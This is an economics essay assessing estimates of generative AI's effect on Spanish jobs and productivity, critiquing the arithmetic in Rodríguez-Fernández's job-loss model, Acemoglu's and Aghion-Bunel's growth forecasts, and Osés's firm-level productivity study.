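The pattern fits Hidalgo's challenge to skill-biased change, since almost half the losses in the model fall on professionals and scientists and none on cleaners or labourers. But Rodríguez-Fernández built in much of this pattern by assuming that high exposure leads to substitution and moderate exposure to complementarity. One of the experiments from which he takes the productivity gain casts doubt on that assumption. Noy and Zhang studied 453 graduate professionals, including managers, consultants and data analysts, and found that giving some of them ChatGPT cut the time for writing tasks by 40 per cent and raised quality by 18 per cent. In the model, these professionals' occupational groups only lose jobs, while the productivity gain goes to shop workers and craftsmen.

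The arithmetic is also puzzling. Rodríguez-Fernández lists three central values besides the exposure score: 22 per cent of tasks are open to automation, employers automate 65 per cent of those within ten years, and 21 per cent of companies use AI. For professionals and scientists, multiplying everything together gives

4,350,000 × 0.63 × 0.22 × 0.65 × 0.21 ≈ 82,000

compared with the 906,000 in the table. For all four groups the product is about 180,000, not two million. The published losses are about eleven times the product in every group, so the total depends on some further step. Counting the effect once for each calendar year from 2025 to 2035 would come very close to the published figures, but the 65 per cent already covers the whole decade. The scenarios don't follow the product either. The pessimistic values multiply to about four times the central ones, while the losses rise only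 from two million to something over 3.5 million.

The estimate is very uncertain. The optimistic scenario has about 700,000 gross job losses. Rodríguez-Fernández says five years would be as plausible a horizon as ten, and the model leaves out the extra demand that lower prices could create. He also explains that the losses represent an amount of work that AI could do. Employers might respond by letting contracts lapse, hiring fewer stand-ins or reorganising the remaining jobs, so the estimate does not mean that two million people would be dismissed.

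He subtracts about 1.61 million new jobs from the losses and arrives at a net loss of some 400,000, or 1.8 per cent of current employment. The figure for new jobs comes from a 2024 report by a Spanish association of telecommunications engineers and the research arm of Randstad, a recruitment company. That report also estimated about two million gross losses and so reached the same net figure, but this is weak confirmation of his estimate because he took the number of new jobs from it.

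Hidalgo predicts far more redistribution than unemployment, so a small net loss of jobs with many people changing jobs would be close to what he expects. But the model doesn't cover the pay of the people who move, so it can't be used to test his forecast of rising inequality.

### From exposure to job losses

Exposure scores have not so far predicted which Spanish jobs would shrink first. The most exposed occupations grew by 14 per cent between 2019 and 2024, compared with 7 per cent for the least exposed, according to figures from the consultancy PwC that Rodríguez-Fernández cites. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so the figures are better evidence of general demand for qualified office workers than of the effects of generative AI. But Quintanilla (2026), in *Los empleos amenazados por la Inteligencia Artificial son los que están creciendo*, reports the same pattern from the BBVA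 and Fedea study of employment, with finance, property and technology among the highly exposed sectors.

One reason is that exposure describes what AI could do, while employment depends on what people use it for. The official survey Rodríguez-Fernández cites covers companies rather than employees, so it shows use by industry, not by occupation. In early 2025, 58.7 per cent of information and communications companies with at least ten employees used AI, compared with 11.4 per cent in construction. Two administrative assistants with the same exposure score can therefore have very different chances of working with AI, depending on whether their employer makes software or builds houses. Company figures also overstate everyday use, since a company counts as a user even if only its marketing department has a chatbot.

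The conversations Tomlinson analysed come closer to measuring how each occupation uses AI. They show high applicability in computing, administration, sales and finance, so AI is already helping with real work in fields that score as exposed on the indices. But they don't show what happens to the jobs afterwards.

To find out, researchers have to follow hiring and dismissals. Cambra de Barcelona set out to do this for Catalonia, using exposure levels adapted from the ILO's approach and records of hiring and collective dismissals from 2023 to 2025. This is a more direct way to look for job losses than multiplying employment by an exposure score, but collective dismissals miss small cuts and expired contracts, two of the ways Rodríguez-Fernández expects employers to adjust. Hiring can also fall because of interest rates or weak exports, so a fall in an exposed industry would not by itself show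 that AI was the cause.

Hidalgo's article also studies how the public sees generative AI and how this influences its introduction, although the abstract gives no survey results. Other surveys suggest that Spaniards worry more about jobs in general than about their own. SINC's *Los españoles confían en que la revolución tecnológica aumentará el empleo* (2023) reports on a 2023 survey with 7,587 interviews by the innovation foundation Cotec and the polling company Sigma Dos. In that survey, 63 per cent of the active population expected machines to replace most current jobs within 15 years, but only 12 per cent thought their own tasks could be automated. Yet 51 per cent of the public expected technology to create more jobs than it destroyed.

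The 63 and the 12 per cent probably cannot both be right about the future. If machines replace most jobs, many people who feel safe will lose theirs. Some respondents may have expected to retire first, but probably too few to explain such a large gap.

Fundación BBVA (2026) found that by July 2026 eight in ten Spanish adults had heard of chatbots such as ChatGPT. It also found that 47 per cent thought AI would improve society, while 39 per cent thought it would make society worse. But opinions about society are a poor guide to what people will do at work. A clerk who is enthusiastic about AI in medicine may still see no reason to retrain if she believes nobody could automate her job.

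## Whether AI can end Spain's weak productivity growth

Spain's economy has outgrown its neighbours' since the pandemic. In a chapter of Esade's *Informe económico y financiero*, published in March 2026, Hidalgo and the Esade economist Josep M. Comajuncosa asked how long that can last. They report that Spanish output grew by 3.5 per cent in 2024 and 2.8 per cent in 2025, and they expected growth of 2.3 per cent in 2026, against 1.3 per cent in the euro area. But output per head is still 18 per cent below the European average. They call the growth largely extensive, meaning that it comes from employing more people rather than from producing more per person.

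Total output is the number of workers multiplied by output per worker, so for small changes

growth of output ≈ growth of employment + growth of output per worker

If a country's employment grows by 2 per cent a year and its output per worker by 1 per cent, its output grows by about 3 per cent. Two thirds of that growth is extensive, meaning that it comes from adding workers. A second country could reach the same 3 per cent with employment growing by 1 per cent and output per worker by 2 per cent. After twenty years, a worker in the first country would produce 22 per cent more than at the start and a worker in the second 49 per cent more, which leaves much more room for higher pay. The first country would also have had to find 49 per cent more workers.

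Comajuncosa and Hidalgo attribute 60 per cent of Spain's growth between 2021 and 2024 to new jobs, which they round up to two thirds. They attribute another 33 per cent to total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital do not explain, and the small remainder to more capital. Their source is the Observatory of Productivity and Competitiveness (OPCE), a project of the BBVA Foundation and the research institute Ivie. Its 2025 report, *La productividad en España. Condicionantes tecnológicos y empresariales* (Pérez García, Mas Ivars and colleagues, 2026), breaks down average annual growth of 4.50 per cent into 2.68 points from labour, 0.38 from capital and 1.44 from total factor productivity.

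Comajuncosa and Hidalgo find the last figure encouraging because it is the highest since 1995. Over the previous quarter-century, the efficiency of Spain's market sectors had fallen by almost 1 per cent a year. But the recovery started from a low base. Total factor productivity fell by 5.5 per cent in 2020, and four years of growth at 1.44 per cent add up to 5.8 per cent, so by 2024 it was barely above its pre-pandemic level. The rise of almost 2 per cent in 2024 is a better sign, because output had recovered two years earlier and the European average fell by 0.7 per cent. Pérez García and colleagues consider four years too short to establish a lasting change.

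Output per worker rose by 1.7 per cent a year over those four years, but output per hour rose by only 0.6 per cent because furloughed employees returned to full hours. Investment also lagged behind hiring, so capital per hour worked fell by 2.8 per cent a year. As capital earns roughly a third of national income, this reduced annual growth in output per hour by about 0.9 points. AI would not make up for that unless companies also invested more. BBVA Research (2025) associates five extra points of private investment with 1.5 points more long-run growth, though this is a correlation across countries.

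Extensive growth needs a steady supply of workers, and Comajuncosa and Hidalgo warn that immigration cannot provide it indefinitely. A shortage of staff is already hurting companies, according to 48 per cent of them. European recovery funds are also running out, and the government will have to tighten its budget. The two economists also fear that the war with Iran will raise energy prices and that tariffs could take about half a point off growth in 2026.

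They want governments to remove obstacles to building homes, help companies grow larger and encourage investment in research, software and training. AI comes last on the list. They write that, with suitable training, it can spur efficiency gains that extensive growth cannot provide. They also name AI among the risks to the world economy, because technology investment and share prices could fall suddenly if the expected productivity gains do not arrive. They don't estimate how large the gain from AI might be or when it might come.

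### From tasks to national productivity

Other economists have tried to estimate the size. Suppose a hotel spends €1 million a year and €50,000 of that goes on answering guests' messages. If AI cuts the cost of this task by 20 per cent, the hotel saves €10,000, or 1 per cent of its total costs, and can provide the same service with 1 per cent fewer resources. For a whole economy, the calculation is roughly

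gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of output from affected tasks × average cost saving

Daron Acemoglu used this formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to forecast the effect on the United States over ten years. He estimated that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by their economic value, and that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of those within the decade. That leaves 4.6 per cent of the economy. For the saving in labour costs he took 27 per cent, the average of two experiments: Noy and Zhang's 40 per cent for writing, and 14 per cent for customer support. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the saving in total cost is about 14.4 per cent. The forecast follows:

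0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent

This is the gain for the whole decade and works out at less than 0.07 per cent a year. Acemoglu treated it as an upper limit because the experiments tested tasks that AI learns easily, and he expected smaller savings on harder ones. Pérez García and colleagues quote his estimate as about 0.1 per cent a year, but that figure refers to labour productivity, which also rises when companies invest more.

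Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula in *AI and Growth* (2024) and got gains of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. That median for one year is about as large as Acemoglu's estimate for ten. They questioned the 23 per cent figure for adoption in particular, because it comes from a study of computer vision, and falling computing costs should make many more tasks worth automating. Even without extreme inputs, the formula can give a much larger result. If AI could affect half of all tasks, companies used it for 60 per cent of those and it cut costs by 23 per cent, the gain would be 6.9 per cent over the decade.

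Aghion and Bunel also looked at earlier technologies. Electricity added about 1.3 points a year to productivity growth in Europe in the 1920s, and computers added about 0.8 points in the United States around 2000. If AI follows either precedent, the gain will be more than ten times Acemoglu's estimate. However, the comparison assumes that AI matters as much as electricity did, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about. Datanoticias' *Qué significa la IA para el crecimiento y el empleo*, a commentary from Paris, likewise rejects both the view that AI will raise productivity only moderately and the view that it will clearly destroy jobs.

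Acemoglu's inputs now look low. His figure for cost savings comes from an early version of ChatGPT and from a customer-support assistant, built on a forerunner of ChatGPT, that a company introduced in 2020 and 2021. Both helped people with single tasks, whereas the best agents now complete many of the whole freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. This suggests that AI could affect a larger share of tasks, but it doesn't show how quickly a Spanish builder or town hall will start using it. The formula also leaves out any effect of AI on the speed of research, which could raise productivity growth for much longer than cheaper office work.

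More recent estimates fall between the two. Dirk Pilat's chapter on AI in the OPCE report uses scenarios that OECD economists published in 2025 for the G7 countries. In these scenarios, AI adds 0.2 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in France and Italy if few companies adopt it and its abilities don't expand. For France, the figure rises to 0.7 points with wider adoption and the necessary skills and investment. The OECD did not model Spain, but Pilat thinks Spain's gains may resemble those of France and Italy and expects them to be modest.

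Spain's output per hour grew by an average of only 0.57 per cent a year between 1995 and 2024. An extra 0.2 points a year would raise that rate by about a third, and 0.7 points would more than double it. To catch up with Europe through AI, Spain would have to gain more from it than other European countries, which will use it too. If Spain gained 0.2 points a year on the European average and nothing else changed, closing the 18 per cent gap in output per head would take about a century. With 0.7 points, it would take 28 years.

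### What Spanish companies have gained so far

According to the European data in the OPCE report, 11.3 per cent of Spanish companies with at least ten workers used AI in 2024, up from 9.2 per cent a year earlier. The EU average rose from 8 to 13.5 per cent, so Spain fell slightly behind. The slowdown that worried Pilat was probably brief, since Funcas reports 21.1 per cent for early 2025. How companies use AI may matter more. In a Bank of Spain survey that Pilat cites, 60 per cent of the companies with AI were only experimenting with it, and 6 per cent used it intensively.

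The most direct Spanish evidence on productivity comes from *Inteligencia artificial y efectos en la productividad laboral*, a 2025 study for Cotec by Ainhoa Osés of the research centre Iseak. It used four rounds of the official survey of companies' technology, from 2020 to early 2024, with about 25,000 companies a year. In the last round, almost 40 per cent of companies with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 9 per cent of those with 10 to 49.

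Osés first looked at companies that did not yet use AI to see which later adopted it. Large companies were about 21 percentage points more likely to do so than small ones with the same productivity, sector and region. Future adopters were already about 20 per cent more productive, but productivity matters far less than size. Her coefficient of 0.0197 applies to the logarithm of productivity, so productivity would have to rise by about 170 per cent to raise the probability of adoption by two points. Osés writes that a 1 per cent rise is enough, which overstates her result a hundredfold.

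To estimate AI's effect on productivity, Osés then compared users with non-users about a year later. She gave extra weight to companies whose choice to use or not use AI was unusual for their group. If one small company in ten adopts AI, for example, each small adopter gets a weight of ten and each small non-adopter a weight of about 1.1, so that small companies count equally among users and non-users. With these weights, companies that used at least one kind of AI were 27 per cent more productive than non-users. Machine learning for data analysis had the largest effect, followed by autonomous robots, vehicles and drones. Software that generates language had no statistically significant effect.

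Osés interprets the 27 per cent as causal, which is probably too generous. The company characteristics she lists for the weighting include size and sector but not earlier productivity. Since she had just shown that adopters start well ahead, some of the 27 per cent may be their old advantage. Her measure of productivity, sales per employee, also rises when a company outsources its cleaning. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 to 57 per cent, and large companies are overrepresented because the survey follows them more regularly.

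The dates are a bigger problem for Hidalgo's subject, generative AI. By the timing Osés describes, the AI use in this comparison dates from early 2022 at the latest, before ChatGPT existed. Her results are evidence about machine learning and robots, and we can learn almost nothing about today's chatbots and agents from the missing effect for language software.

If AI really made companies 27 per cent more productive, as she estimates, its adoption by companies that employ a tenth of Spain's workers would raise national productivity by about 2.7 per cent, four times the gain Acemoglu forecasts over a decade. If the true effect were a quarter as large, the national gain would match his forecast.

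### What could hold Spain back

Comajuncosa and Hidalgo argue that the small size of Spanish companies is a structural limit on efficiency, and Osés's adoption figures support them. Pilat reports that among companies that considered AI but decided against it, almost 80 per cent did so because they lacked the expertise and almost 70 per cent because it was too expensive, while fewer than 10 per cent thought it would be useless. A company with 300 employees can spread a data specialist's salary over many more sales than a company with 15. But generative AI may be easier for small companies to adopt than earlier technologies were, because a chatbot subscription costs little and needs no new machinery. Company size should matter less for using AI to draft letters than for connecting it to stock records.

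Hidalgo is also concerned about investment in intangible assets, such as software, research, training and better organisation. Spain spent 7.5 per cent of GDP on these in 2023, compared with 9.9 per cent in Germany and 14.2 per cent in France, according to Pérez García and colleagues. Such spending often lowers measured productivity at first. For example, when employees spend a month organising customer records for AI to use, statisticians count their hours but see no extra output until later. Weak productivity figures in the first years could therefore mean either that AI had failed or that its benefits had not yet appeared in the data.

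Pilat gives considerable weight to poor management, which is not among Comajuncosa and Hidalgo's priorities. In many small Spanish companies, the owner is also the manager and has little advanced training. International surveys also find that advanced management practices are less common in Spain than in Germany or Sweden, or even Italy or Poland. An owner can buy AI quickly, but someone still has to decide which tasks to give it, who checks the results and what employees should do with the time they save. Without those decisions, a company may pay for the software and keep working as before.

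The evidence on skills is mixed. Comajuncosa and Hidalgo report that 66.2 per cent of Spaniards have basic digital skills, compared with 55.6 per cent of Europeans. Yet Spanish adults score below the OECD average in reading, arithmetic and problem-solving, and their employers invest little in training. Knowing how to use an app doesn't help much in spotting a wrong figure in an AI-written report. This supports Hidalgo's condition that training must accompany AI, although he and Comajuncosa don't specify what the training should cover or who should pay for it.

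Spain's mix of industries limits the gain too. The industries that use AI most intensively produce only 13 per cent of Spain's output, compared with 17 per cent in France. The labour shortages that Comajuncosa and Hidalgo describe are also worst in sectors where AI can help least. They affect 63 per cent of construction companies and 54 per cent of farms, and the OECD considers only 10 to 30 per cent of tasks in these sectors exposed to AI.

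National productivity also depends on whether the companies that use AI well can grow. Pérez García and colleagues calculated in an earlier report that productivity would rise by almost 5 per cent if Spain's lagging companies caught up with the median one. That is more than seven times Acemoglu's forecast, and much of it would require only technology and methods that other Spanish companies already use. AI could widen the gap, since the most productive companies tend to adopt it first. The country would then gain most if workers moved to those companies, but the housing problems that concern Hidalgo could stop them. Adoption is especially high in Madrid and the Basque Country, two of the regions where he and Comajuncosa see no real improvement in homebuilding. A worker from Extremadura who is offered a better job in Madrid may have to turn it down because she can't afford the rent.
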